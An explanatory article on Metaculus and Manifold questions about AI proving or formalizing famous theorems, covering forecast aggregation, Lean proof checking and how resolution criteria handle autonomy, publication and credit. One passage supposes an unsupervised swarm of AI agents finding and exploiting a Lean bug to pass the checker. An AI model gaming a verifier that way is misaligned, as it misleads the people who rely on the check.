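# Forecasting questions on AI proving and formalizing major theorems, 2020 to 2026

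## How a forecasting question about a proof works

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, published with rules for settling its answer. Since 2020, users of the websites Metaculus and Manifold have written many such questions about AI and mathematics, asking when an AI will prove a famous conjecture (a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved), write a publishable result, or turn a landmark proof into a form that a computer can check. Some of these things have happened. In 2026, AI systems produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September of that year, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) discussed it a day later.

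Whether one of these events settles a forecasting question depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the question ends YES or NO, or on which date. The outcome under these rules quite often differs from what headlines suggest, partly because of how the two sites work and partly because of what mathematicians mean by a proof.

### Metaculus: a median of forecasts

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly, without having them buy shares or stake money, and stresses in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it does not run a prediction market. On a yes/no question, each eligible user enters a number between 0.1% and 99.9%. The site combines these numbers into the community prediction, which its FAQ describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In the formula the site has used, the nth-oldest standing forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n,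 so with 100 forecasts, the newest 12 carry about half the total weight. One extreme forecast barely moves the median, but a dozen regular users who update after a piece of news can move it considerably.

The median forecast can also move without any news. In the FAQ's example, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%, though neither of the other two has changed their mind. On a question with twenty forecasters, small changes of this kind mean very little.

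Questions that begin with "When" need a distribution instead of a single number. Each user draws one or more bell curves over a range of dates, and the site reports the community's median date with the 25th and 75th percentiles (the quartiles). The range can have open bounds, which let forecasters put probability on dates before it starts or after it ends. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, posed by the Metaculus user isinlor (2020), is a yes/no question, but a copy of its page stored in November 2025 or later also lists a related date question with the estimate "Jun 2035 (<01 Jan 2030 - Mar 2044)". The median is June 2035 and the upper quartile is March 2044. The lower quartile is before 1 January 2030, where the range starts, so the forecasters together put at least a quarter of their probability on dates before the range.

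Anyone with an account may propose a question on Metaculus, but moderators select and edit the proposals, and only administrators can resolve questions. Administrators follow the text of the resolution criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract, even where the background section conflicts with it. They may add a clarification while a question is open, mostly when the question is new or its rules contradict each other, but they try not to change its meaning for people who have already forecast. Besides YES and NO, a question can resolve as Ambiguous, when nobody can establish what happened, or as Annulled (an option since April 2023), when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Neither of these counts towards anyone's score. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus names a person or panel, called a Resolution Council, to decide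 the outcome.

### Manifold: a price set by traders

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana, which cannot be converted into cash. Every new user gets 1,000 mana. A YES share pays one mana if the market resolves YES and nothing otherwise, so its price works as a probability. If the price is 0.50 and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, the trader expects a profit of 0.10 mana on each YES share. Buying shares pushes the price up, and once it reaches 0.60, buying more is no longer profitable. Manifold matches trades first with other users' standing offers and then with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price.

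The market price gives more weight to people who stake more mana, while the Metaculus median gives more weight to people who forecast more recently. A single bet moves the price further when the market has less liquidity, which is the pool of mana available to trade against. If a market about an obscure conjecture has little liquidity, one confident user can set the price for weeks.

The larger difference is who decides how a question resolves. On Manifold, anyone can open a market without prior review, and its creator resolves it and may use their own judgment. The creator may also hold a position in it. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have overtaken. These clarifications can appear below the original text as dated entries, some of which a program writes by summarizing the creator's comments, as on Manifold's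 *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*. The rules that decide a market may therefore be much newer than the market, so its early and late prices may refer to somewhat different questions.

Under Manifold's guide for moderators, they may overrule a creator when everyone agrees that the resolution is wrong. If the creator's reading can be defended, "even if poorly", they may comment but must not change the resolution. If the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on a reading. Otherwise, they resolve the market N/A, which cancels it and returns the mana.

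Neither arrangement eliminates unclear questions. A LessWrong post, *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, compares the two sites and notes that many Metaculus questions still resolve ambiguously despite the review, and that the long criteria make questions slower to write and read.

### Informal and formal proofs

A proof derives a statement from accepted starting points (axioms and earlier theorems) by steps that allow no exceptions. A conjecture becomes a theorem when it is proved, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so one even number above 2 that is not such a sum would disprove it.

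Nearly all mathematical proofs are informal. Mathematicians write them for other mathematicians, skip the steps that an expert can fill in, and rely on colleagues and journal referees to catch mistakes. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a program can check. Formalization means turning a known informal proof into a formal one, and it is called autoformalization when an AI does it. A formal proof can come long after the informal one. According to Lean's developers, Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Richard Taylor in the 1990s, and the complete formal version came about three decades later.

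The relevant language is Lean, a proof assistant whose first version Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft in 2013 for proving computer code correct. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes how a proof assistant is used. The user states a theorem in the formal language and then writes a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. Lean translates the tactics into one long program, the proof term. Whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, a small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, checks that term against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects it if any step does not follow.

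Most people formalizing a proof build on Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics formalized in Lean. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Michael Rothgang counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, with 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom are maintainers who can accept contributions. Formal proofs tend to be much longer than the originals. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, and a commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* reports factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

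### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean's acceptance of a proof almost settles whether the steps of the argument are correct, but people still have to check two things.

One thing to check is what the proof assumes. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof so that an author can work on the rest of a file first. It uses an axiom that, as Lean's documentation warns, can prove anything. A theorem can look finished even if a lemma it depends on indirectly still uses "sorry". According to Lean's language reference, the blue double check marks that tell a user a proof has gone through appear even then. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For an ordinary complete proof, the list contains only the three standard axioms used throughout Mathlib.

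Some real cases are less clear. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper on a conjecture about finite fields, comes with a formal proof that contains no "sorry" but uses four axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Two of them are results that the paper cites from the literature without formally proving them. The other two let Lean run 25 large computations outside the kernel, so a reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well. The paper states all this openly, and it is a reasonable way to do mathematics. But if a forecasting question says only "a formal proof of the conjecture" and doesn't mention axioms, its wording doesn't settle whether this proof counts.

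The other thing is the statement, because the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, not as they meant it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) identifies definitions as the weak spot. If "multiplication" in the library were not really multiplication, a flawless proof about it would be worthless. A small slip can also change the meaning of a statement. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and an identity that holds for all integers can fail if someone declares the variables as natural numbers. *AIProver* (2026) presents an autoformalization system whose instructions warn the model that a statement that compiles in the wrong number type is not faithful to the original. The instructions also forbid the model to weaken the statement or to add hypotheses that make it trivial.

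Lean users distinguish between a proof that exploits a flaw in the software and a proof of the wrong theorem. Hernández drew this distinction in a chat among Lean users, where he and Rute discussed how an adversary could fool the system (Rute and Hernández 2025). Commenters on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* thought a wrong statement was much more likely, because the known bugs seem to appear only in contrived examples, though one thought an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might find and exploit such a bug. Blog comments are weak evidence, but whichever failure is more likely, somebody who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the statement.

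### Writing the question

Take an invented example: "Will an AI prove conjecture X by 2030?" Almost every word in it needs a rule.

The question needs to fix one statement of X, ideally by pointing to a published text, because conjectures come in versions (in every dimension or only in three, for all numbers or for all sufficiently large ones) and an AI may well settle a weaker version first. X may also turn out to be false. If an AI finds a counterexample, it has settled the conjecture without proving it, so a question that asks only for a proof would resolve NO, even though its author probably wanted to know whether an AI could settle X. Writing "prove or disprove" fixes this. Authors who do not want to bet on a single X can point to a list, and two lists are common. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each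 in 2000; only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved when the first of these forecasting questions opened. The Erdős problems are the more than a thousand questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, ranging from easy to apparently hopeless, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a public website.

"An AI" is harder to define. Mathematicians have used computers to check large numbers of cases since the proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, but that is not what people mean by an AI proving a theorem. An AI's role can range from helping a researcher with one lemma to producing a finished proof from the bare statement. A question writer who cares about the difference needs an autonomy clause, a criterion that limits what humans may contribute, and a way to find out what they did contribute, which is usually a company's own account.

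The question writer also has to define "prove", and can ask for an informal proof, a formal one, or either. A proof assistant's kernel can't check an informal proof, so the question needs another test of correctness. A publication clause requires the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and an acceptance clause requires mathematicians generally to accept it. Both guard against mistaken claims of a proof, but they delay resolution. A formal proof avoids the wait, but the criteria should then rule out "sorry" and extra axioms and say who confirms that the formal statement matches the theorem. The criteria should also say whether the proof must be new. A Metaculus question about whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026 resolved Ambiguous after the feature turned out to exist already when the question opened. The same problem could arise if a conjecture turned out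 to have a forgotten proof in an old journal.

The resolver, who applies the question's criteria, may be a Metaculus staff member, the creator of a Manifold market, or a judge named in the criteria. Few resolvers will be specialists in the field of X.

The last part of the question is the date. "By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. The deadline can apply to the day the proof is announced, posted, or published in a journal, or to when experts stop arguing about it. Metaculus by default uses the day the event met the criteria, even if the administrators decide later.

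Suppose a company posts a complete Lean proof of X on 20 December 2029, which its model found after a mathematician suggested the key lemma, and a journal publishes a readable version in 2031. If the criteria require only a formal proof before 1 January 2030, the answer is YES. If they also require publication by that date, the answer is NO. A strict autonomy clause would also make it NO, because the mathematician supplied the key lemma. Metaculus warns question writers that a heavy burden of proof tips a yes/no question towards NO. A forecast of 10% on a strict version that requires publication may come from someone who doubts that AI can do the mathematics, or from someone who expects it to but doubts that a journal will publish the proof in time.

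Three difficulties recur in the real questions. First, an AI's "solution" may be a rediscovery of one already in print, whether the system looked it up or derived it again. Second, humans help by choosing the problem, hinting at a method or repairing the argument, and outsiders can seldom tell how much they contributed. Third, a proof on paper and a formal proof may appear years apart, so criteria written for one can fit the other poorly.

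## 2020 to 2023: the first questions

The first questions mostly use facts a layperson can look up, such as a paper's listed authors or the journal that published it, as a stand-in for the mathematics. This makes them easy to resolve. But a journal can publish a trivial result with a program listed as an author, and an AI can prove a major theorem without being listed. The resolution can therefore differ from the answer to what the question writers probably wanted to know.

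### A program among the authors

Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* concerns a single journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, which many mathematicians regard as the best in their field. Metaculus numbers questions roughly in order of creation, so this one, number 4880, is probably slightly older than number 4923, which opened in August 2020. Somebody resolves it by checking the journal's author lists. Whoever wrote the question presumably relied on the journal's standards to ensure that the mathematics is serious, and on the authorship credit to show that the program did a good part of it.

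The name shows much less than that. io9's *The software program who publishes papers in mathematics journals* describes Shalosh B. Ekhad, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's computer, which had co-authored several papers in respected journals well before 2020. In one case, it ran 37 calculations in less than a second to evaluate a formula for the number of integer triangles with a given perimeter. That is useful work, but few people would call it doing mathematics as a co-author does.

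Authors can also list a program as a co-author to make a point. *When Should Co-Authorship Be Given to AI?* discusses whether an AI that contributes significantly to a paper deserves credit for it. Only its fourth author, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is a person. The first three are OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (listed under the surname "Transformer"), the reference manager EndNote ("Note") and Microsoft's spellchecker.

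The *Annals* would probably not print either kind of paper, so the choice of journal protects the question from a silly resolution. It doesn't prevent the opposite error, where an AI does the mathematics but isn't credited as an author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The post was prompted by OpenAI's paper on Erdős's unit distance problem. The paper's only listed author is "OpenAI", which is a company rather than a computer program, so question 4880 would probably have stayed open even if the *Annals* had printed the paper as it stood.

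Mathematicians also disagree about whether the rule is right. Some have signed the Leiden Declaration, which affirms "the humanity of authorship". Others declined because they think an AI that generates a valid proof can sometimes deserve authorship. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, the mathematician Michael Harris calls the Declaration's position a political statement and denies that it follows logically from the concept of an author. If he is right, when 4880 resolves depends at least as much on the politics of the profession as on theorem-proving systems. In a copy from January 2025, the forecasters put 9.3% on dates after 2099, which could reflect doubts about AI or a belief that the *Annals* will never list a program as an author.

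### Credit for a Millennium problem

On 14 August 2020, isinlor opened question 4923, which asks whether AI will get the credit for solving the next Millennium Prize Problem. It became far more popular than the authorship question, with 230 forecasters and 48 comments by late 2025.

The word "next" means that the answer depends on whether a person or an AI solves a problem first. If a person proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2027 and an AI solves the other five problems a year later, the answer is still NO on the plain meaning of the title. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how fast both humans and AI will make progress. Someone who thinks AI is mediocre at mathematics but that humans are completely stuck could reasonably give a high probability.

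"Solved" can mean several things too. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, will consider only a complete solution to the problem as its official description defines it. At least two years must pass after publication in a qualifying outlet, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept the solution, as judged by the Institute at its sole discretion. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, it will consider a solution in either direction. The question closes to forecasts at the end of 2029 and is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2034. If the resolver applies the Institute's conditions and keeps to that schedule, only a solution published by the end of 2032 can count. A resolver who goes by expert opinion could decide much sooner. This difference began to matter in practice when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026.

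The title also gives no rule for dividing the credit if a mathematician and an AI solve the problem together. The related date question on the same Metaculus page is stricter. An AI "operating independently" must settle a Millennium problem or determine that it is undecidable (that the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute it), and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the proof. Any comparison of the two forecasts has to allow for the independence and publication requirements.

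### A paper in a leading journal

Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022), number 11929, opened on 23 July 2022 and can stay open until 2050. The paper must appear in one of the top 50 scientific journals in the Scimago ranking, which is based on citations and gives more weight to those from prestigious journals. The ranking covers all of science, so a medical paper with no theorems could resolve the question.

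Publication here is a proxy for the ability to do science, but it has already proved unreliable at a lower level. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, wrote a machine-learning paper that passed peer review for a workshop. According to Scientific American, the work took 15 hours and cost about $140, while a graduate student might spend a full semester on a first workshop paper. But Maria Liakata, a language researcher who was not involved, saw no real novelty in the approach. Workshops are much less selective than top-50 journals, but these reviewers evidently did not require much originality.

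The phrase "AI-written" creates a different problem, because readers usually cannot tell who wrote a paper. Manifold's *Will a published research paper be revealed to have been written by an AI before 2025* at least makes disclosure part of the test. That market's page mentions a study of ChatGPT's performance on the United States medical licensing exam. The study's preprint, later published in *PLOS Digital Health*, credited ChatGPT as an author, but that doesn't establish that ChatGPT wrote it. If a researcher had a model write an entire paper and didn't disclose it, the paper could appear in *Nature* without anyone resolving question 11929. That question was still open in June 2026, with 23 forecasters and one comment.

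### Barnett's market, clause by clause

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on forecasting AI, opened a market with much longer criteria. Manifold's *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* has more than 500 words of rules, and Barnett mentioned in the comments that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had written the question. (A bot that also ran on GPT-4 turned up among the traders and called a price of about 70% slightly optimistic.)

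A conjecture is "important" if it appears on the Open Problem Garden website, on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list, or in Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory*. This rule avoids arguments about importance, but it also admits small problems, because Guy collected curiosities along with famous conjectures. The criteria refer to lists that these sources "maintain", but Guy's is a printed book and he died in 2020, so some of its problems may have been solved years ago. An AI that "solved" one of those would have rediscovered a known result. The criteria address this only indirectly, by requiring that the AI's idea differ from previous approaches.

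The AI must "fully" solve the conjecture, so a better bound would be enough for YES only if that bound was itself the listed conjecture. One trader expected that better bounds for some problem would be enough.

The solution must then appear in a reputable journal. The first version accepted only the *Annals*, the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* and *Inventiones Mathematicae*. Traders objected that other journals ranked about as high, and one asked how likely it was that any of these three would accept a solution to a listed problem. Barnett agreed to rewrite the clause the same day. The new version accepts any journal that has rigorous peer review, is indexed in MathSciNet, Web of Science or Scopus, and has an impact factor of at least 1.0.

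An impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. A great many journals meet the new threshold, although some respectable specialist journals still fall below it because mathematicians cite slowly. Anyone who had bought NO because the *Annals* is hard to get into was now betting on a much easier question. The remaining clauses, which are the difficult ones, did not change, and Manifold still showed the same text in July 2025.

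The reviewers must consider the proof valid, and the paper must then go six months without being retracted or shown to be wrong, a shorter wait than the Clay Institute's two years. But under the rules for NO, the AI must solve the conjecture "according to the above criteria" before 2030, which suggests that publication must also happen by then. Mathematics journals often take more than a year to review a difficult paper, so the AI may need to finish the proof by around 2028.

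The article must also explicitly credit the AI and describe its role. It should explain why the AI's discovery was necessary, how it differs from earlier approaches and how it affected the rest of the solution. It should also give evidence that the discovery was a major challenge for humans, for instance by citing failed attempts. Mathematicians don't normally write papers like this. The necessity condition is especially awkward, because the article should show that without the AI's discovery the conjecture would remain unsolved or the proof would be invalid. Authors can show that their own proof needs a certain lemma, but they can hardly show that nobody would have found another proof.

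One trader guessed that the chance of an AI completely solving an important conjecture on its own was above 90%, but that the conditions on how the article describes the solution might lower the chance of YES to around 40%.

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs a benchmark of open mathematical problems, also relies heavily on what authors say about an AI's contribution. In a 2026 case, one author said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear", and another said that humans had made some of the most important decisions, so Epoch declined to count the problem as solved by AI. Under Barnett's rules, honest statements like these in the article would make a YES resolution very hard to justify, even if the AI had supplied the main idea.

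### Search or insight

The most ambitious clause requires the AI to have "autonomously discovered the primary breakthrough, insight, or technique". GPT-4's draft defines this with a thought experiment in which a mathematician who worked in the same area a few years earlier receives a summary of the breakthrough, limited to 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols. The summary must be enough that the mathematician would likely have solved the whole conjecture within a year, using no AI more advanced than those of 2015.

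The idea behind the test is sensible, because if a short hint is all that a human expert was missing, whoever found the hint did the creative part. But the test favours conjectures that can be proved with a single idea. An AI might write a 300-page proof that needs twenty new ideas, none of which gets an expert very far without the others. That would be a greater achievement than finding one clever trick, but it could fail the test because no summary of the permitted length would let a human finish the proof in a year.

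The traders worried instead about brute force. Bolton Bailey's main reason for expecting YES was that someone would take a listed problem with a large space of possible counterexamples and search it with the help of machine learning. Another trader doubted that this would count, since it resembled existing computer-aided techniques. A third compared it to the work of Marijn Heule, who uses SAT solvers, and complained that Heule's enormous proofs had produced no insight. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula, and mathematicians can encode certain problems as such formulas. One of Heule's proofs, from 2016, takes up about 200 terabytes. Nobody can compress the case-checking in such a proof into 5,000 words, and humans devised the encoding, so the proof very likely fails the clause.

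A counterexample is different, because a search can be huge and its result tiny. One trader pointed to a "legendary paper" on a problem that had been open for hundreds of years until a computer cracked it. The description fits the short paper of 1966 in which Lander and Parkin refuted a conjecture of Euler's with the equation

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Euler had conjectured that a sum of two, three or four positive fifth powers is never a fifth power. A mathematician who received this one-line counterexample a few years earlier could have checked it by hand in an afternoon, so it easily passes the length test. It is less clear whether four numbers and their sum count as an "insight", which the trader himself called a philosophical question.

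He thought a better example came from graph theory, which studies networks of points and connecting lines. In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021), Adam Wagner used machine learning to refute several lesser-known conjectures. His program writes each graph as a string of characters. A neural network takes the characters so far and gives probabilities for the next one, and the program uses these to generate a batch of graphs. It scores each graph by how close it comes to violating the conjecture, keeps the best ones, and adjusts the network to produce similar graphs more often. The program repeats this process and uses no prior knowledge of the problem.

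One of the refuted conjectures, by Aouchiche and Hansen, concerns distances in graphs. The trader summarized the key idea as attaching enough copies of K₄ (four points, each connected to the other three) to a path until the bound fails. According to *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025), Wagner ran the program for a few days on graphs with 30 points, and it returned a particular graph. Somebody has to recognize the general pattern in such a graph. If Wagner did this, the autonomy clause becomes hard to apply even here.

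The learning wasn't always essential, either. Wagner's method needed 5,000 iterations to refute another conjecture, from the graph-theory program AutoGraphiX. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) reports that Monte Carlo searches, which explore randomly chosen continuations and follow up the promising ones, refuted the same conjecture within seconds. The faster method is arguably the less intelligent one, but it doesn't try every possibility either, since there are over a billion connected graphs with 11 points alone. Any line between "AI" and "brute force" would therefore have to be drawn somewhere within a range of search methods.

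Łukasz Wiklendt drew such a line for another market, Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*. He said that something like the computer proof of the four-colour theorem would not count, but that AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, would. His reason was that AlphaTensor had learned parameters that captured the essence of the problem, whereas an enumeration just goes through all the combinations. By this standard, Wagner's network probably counts and a plain Monte Carlo search probably doesn't, even if both find the same graph. Under Barnett's length test, both would get the same result, because the test applies to the discovery and not the method. A trader complained that Wiklendt had given examples on both sides but no way to evaluate a new case.

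Mathematicians had struggled with the same distinction in the 1980s, when the Fredkin Foundation set up prizes for automatic theorem proving. Its Leibniz Prize was for a "substantial" theorem in whose proof the computer played a major role. According to criteria quoted in Columbia University course slides, the result had to be a natural candidate for one of the better journals and for an American Mathematical Society prize or even a Fields Medal. The computer's role, "though obviously difficult to define precisely", could not be merely auxiliary. The Foundation left that judgment to a committee of experts. Barnett's market also has a journal test and an insight test, but its rule is harder to apply and its creator has no committee to help.

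### The work of a co-author

Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #4*, probably from about the same time judging by the benchmarks it uses, treats authorship more flexibly. Traders estimate how many months will pass between a single AI model scoring at least 95% on three benchmarks and the publication of a mathematics paper with an AI as first author or joint first author. The benchmarks are miniF2F (competition problems stated in formal languages), MATH (competition problems in ordinary notation) and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

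The creator then loosens the authorship requirement. The AI need only get credit for significant contributions both to "deciding what to prove" and to the proof. Both are required because the creator wants the AI to do the work of a mathematician rather than a proof assistant. A publisher's ban on AI authors, the problem with question 4880, no longer matters, because a human author can say that he would have named the AI as a co-author had it been human.

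The two Manifold markets are therefore based on different ideas of what a mathematician's work is. Barnett's market requires the AI to solve a problem that people have already put on a list. That would not pass the main test in Benchmark Gap #4, because someone else decided what to prove. But an AI that posed and proved a modest theorem of its own could satisfy Benchmark Gap #4 without solving any problem in Guy's book.

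The creator also accepts a statement that the result "could not have been obtained without the assistance of the AI". This greatly weakens the main test. A system that only checked a crucial lemma might have been indispensable, and its user might say so in print, but checking lemmas is exactly the proof-assistant work that the creator wanted to exclude.

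## June 2023 to August 2025: deadlines, autonomy rules, fixed lists and named judges

Most of the next questions were still about famous problems. Their writers focused on the rules about human help, and for two of the questions they also reconsidered who should judge the outcome and by what standard.

### Millennium problems on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), number 17432, opened on 20 June 2023 with a deadline of the end of June 2025. Unlike isinlor's question about the next problem to be solved, it wasn't a race between people and AI. Metaculus closed the question on 30 June 2025 and resolved it No on 22 July. By then, 87 people had forecast, and the community prediction stood at 0.1%. The resolution was straightforward because there was no serious candidate for a solution.

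A Manifold market with nearly the same title and deadline, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, resolved NO on 1 July. Its criteria require at least two reputable papers, in journals or on the preprint site arXiv, showing that an AI solved one of the problems. The AI must be the "primary solver", though humans may have trained or directed it. The academic world must accept the solution, but acceptance by the Clay Institute is not required. If experts disagree, resolution can wait until they reach a consensus.

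That market's list of six problems mistakenly includes "the Diophantine Equation", which is not a Millennium problem, in place of P versus NP. If an AI had settled P versus NP before the deadline, the creator would have had to choose between the list as written and what everyone understood it to mean.

Accepting preprints avoids the wait for a journal, but arXiv does not referee papers, and two plausible-looking but worthless ones would be easy to find, so a lot depends on the word "reputable". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, counted the algebraic geometry papers posted there in September and October 2025 with "Hodge conjecture" in the title or abstract. He recalls in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that there were 12 or 13, and that all but one were nonsense, apparently written by language models. Such papers used to take him ten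 seconds to dismiss, but now take a few minutes because the introductions read well.

Question 28536, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), opened on 1 October 2024 and stays open until 2070. It is the date question that appears on the page of isinlor's question, which requires independence and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. From the title alone, "operating independently" could mean that the AI works without hints on a problem a person assigned or that it chooses the problem itself, and only the second is full independence.

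The undecidability clause covers a case that most of the other questions ignore, and it matters more for P versus NP than for the Riemann hypothesis. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could confirm a counterexample, and the accepted axioms would then refute the hypothesis. A proof that the axioms can neither prove nor refute it would therefore show that it is true. There is no such argument for P versus NP, so an undecidability result would leave the original question unanswered. The title also requires that a journal publish the AI's "proof or disproof", which fits an undecidability result only if "proof" includes a proof that the problem is undecidable.

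### "No new mathematical insights"

The Manifold users AlanTuring and Yaqubali opened a family of markets on the Millennium problems with a more detailed autonomy clause. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and the markets for 2035 and 2050 use the standard version. People may design, train, fine-tune or prompt the model, but the AI must produce the complete logical argument on its own. Human help is limited to setting up the architecture, curating publicly available training data and checking the formatting, with "no new mathematical insights" from people.

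The wording of the 2035 market in Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* was stricter and shorter, and looks like an earlier version. It barred any human assistance "during the solution process", which could exclude even a prompt. It also included a line, missing from the longer version, stating that Manifold itself would resolve the question.

Allowing prompts makes the clause more realistic, but a prompt can contain mathematics. For Navier–Stokes, a person might tell the model to look for a fluid flow that breaks down in finite time rather than try to prove that none does. That one sentence picks one of two opposite answers to a problem that has been open for generations. A person might also tell the model to read a particular paper from 1995. Nothing in that paper is new, but knowing that it matters could be a large part of the solution.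 In both cases, a resolver could defend ruling either way.

The condition on training data is harder to meet than its author probably intended. Litt suspects that experts at OpenAI have generated a lot of data in optimization, their own field, and used their expertise to guide the models. If so, a literal reader could disqualify a model from the start because some of its training data was private, though few resolvers would read the condition that strictly.

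In the comments on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?*, the longer version of the 2035 market, a trader asked why an AI would solve a problem before humans working with an AI did, and thought the price should be at most 5%. The reply pointed to protein folding, which AI solved after humans had programmed it to. The trader has the better argument, because a mathematician with the best model can do whatever the model does alone and can also give it hints, so the first solution may well involve human hints. The protein example shows only that human knowledge can enter through a system's design, which the clause permits. When another trader asked about a solution in which AI played a major role but a human got the prize, the answer was "A human cannot provide any part of the solution." A similar question under Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence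 solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?* had no reply in the stored copy.

The evidence for questions in this family can be either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the Clay Institute has officially accepted. Because the Institute has a two-year wait, its acceptance will rarely come first. The paper must also show that an AI generated the proof, which again depends on what the authors disclose.

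Two Manifold markets in the family are about the year of the solution, but they date it differently. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* uses the date when the qualifying paper first became public, even as a preprint. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, whose title differs only in its capitals, uses the year the peer-reviewed paper was published. If a company posts a proof in November 2029 and a journal publishes it in 2031, the first market resolves to 2025–2029 and the second to 2030–2049.

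Their prices also mean different things. The market that counts preprints resolves N/A if no AI has met the criteria by 2051, so its prices estimate when AI will solve a problem, assuming it does so by then. Prices in the other market also cover much later solutions, because it has brackets up to 2099 and an "Other" option.

### Credit for a shared proof

The user Grothenfla set a looser standard in Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, which requires that people credit the AI as the "principal solver", not merely as a tool that assisted mathematicians. The question could still resolve YES if a mathematician contributed one useful lemma, which would rule out a YES under the strict clause. Grothenfla also requires publication in a reputable mathematics journal and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide, which are close to the Clay Institute's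 own conditions, but does not require the Institute's recognition, so the two-year wait does not apply.

AJama's Manifold market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* has a separate answer for collaboration. "Pure Human Effort" means a proof without significant AI assistance, "AI Model" means that an AI "(mostly) independently" generated it, and "Human-AI Collaboration" means substantial contributions from both. This split is sensible because a joint proof doesn't have to be credited to one side. But "mostly" makes the last two answers overlap. If a person supplies one decisive idea and the AI does everything else, the AI worked mostly independently and the person still contributed something substantial. Such a case arose in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. In his account, quoted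 in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he guided the early steps and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

AJama's fourth answer, "No proof", has a worse defect. Under the criteria, the market resolves N/A if nobody produces a verified proof by 2028, so a trader who correctly buys "No proof" gets a refund and no profit. The answer still stood at 75% in one stored copy. Either the traders expected AJama to pay it out anyway, or they hadn't read that rule.

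The market with the fewest formal requirements is Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, about the mathematician Javier Gómez Serrano and his collaborators at Google DeepMind. It requires only that domain experts agree the team has solved the problem, not journal publication or the Clay prize. The quoted rules contain no autonomy clause, so a proof by people who used neural networks would count. They do require a "general solution", an awkward phrase here because a single flow that breaks down would settle the problem. A commenter linked the team's paper on unstable singularities, which are breakdowns of that sort in fluid equations.

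### Besiroglu's bet with Litt

In March 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, made a bet with Litt about the general quality of AI research rather than a specific problem. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms for Manifold's traders in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The best AI models of March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* was publishing in 2025. They must work autonomously, with no detailed guidance relevant to the research. Each paper may use up to $100,000 of inference compute, which covers running a trained model but not training it. Litt decides the outcome.

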